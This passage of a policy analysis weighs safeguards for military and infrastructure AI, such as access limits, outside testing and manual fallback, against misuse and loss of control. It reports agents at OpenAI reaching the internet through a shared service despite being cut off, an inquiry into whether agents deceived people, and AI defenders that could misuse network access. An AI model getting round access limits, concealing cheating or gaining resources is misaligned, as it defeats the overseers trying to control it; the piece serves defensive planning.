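| Limits on what AI can open, change or send | A hijacked agent can't edit a target list | A system has fewer ways to gain resources |
| Independent testing and investigation | Outsiders can find errors that a supplier missed or played down | Outsiders can find cheating or concealment |
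| Manual fallback | Water and supplies keep moving during a failure | People can afford to switch the AI off |
| A second source and enough time for each target | Fewer mistaken strikes | Almost none |
| Up-to-date target databases | Fewer strikes on places like the school in Minab | None |
| Research on controlling systems more capable than people | Little so far | Potentially decisive |
| An international halt to training more capable models | Little effect on systems already in use | Buys time, if countries comply |

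Limits on access work only if the agent can't get around them. OpenAI cut its agents off from the internet but left them a shared service that could reach it. Military networks need to be checked for similar gaps, because an agent that can't send files itself may be able to make another program send them.

Independent testing is difficult. METR, which led the outside investigation at OpenAI, says a full inquiry should establish which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although they say it made no important removals without disclosing them. Investigators of a military AI system would face much stricter secrecy.

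A measure can also help with one concern and worsen the other. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* recommends AI defences, backup systems that don't depend on computers, and efforts to stop AI cyberweapons from spreading. An AI defender may be the only thing fast enough to stop an AI attacker, but it needs access to much of the network it protects, and it could misuse that access. A utility can limit the danger by letting the defender disconnect an office computer but not create accounts or change a pump controller's program.

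Manual fallback helps prevent loss of control because people hesitate to switch off a system they can't do without. Since the incident, OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert about an agent to pause its work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A laboratory that pauses a test loses only time and money, but a grid operator in a cold spell or a headquarters under attack could follow the same rule only if its staff had recently practised working without the AI.
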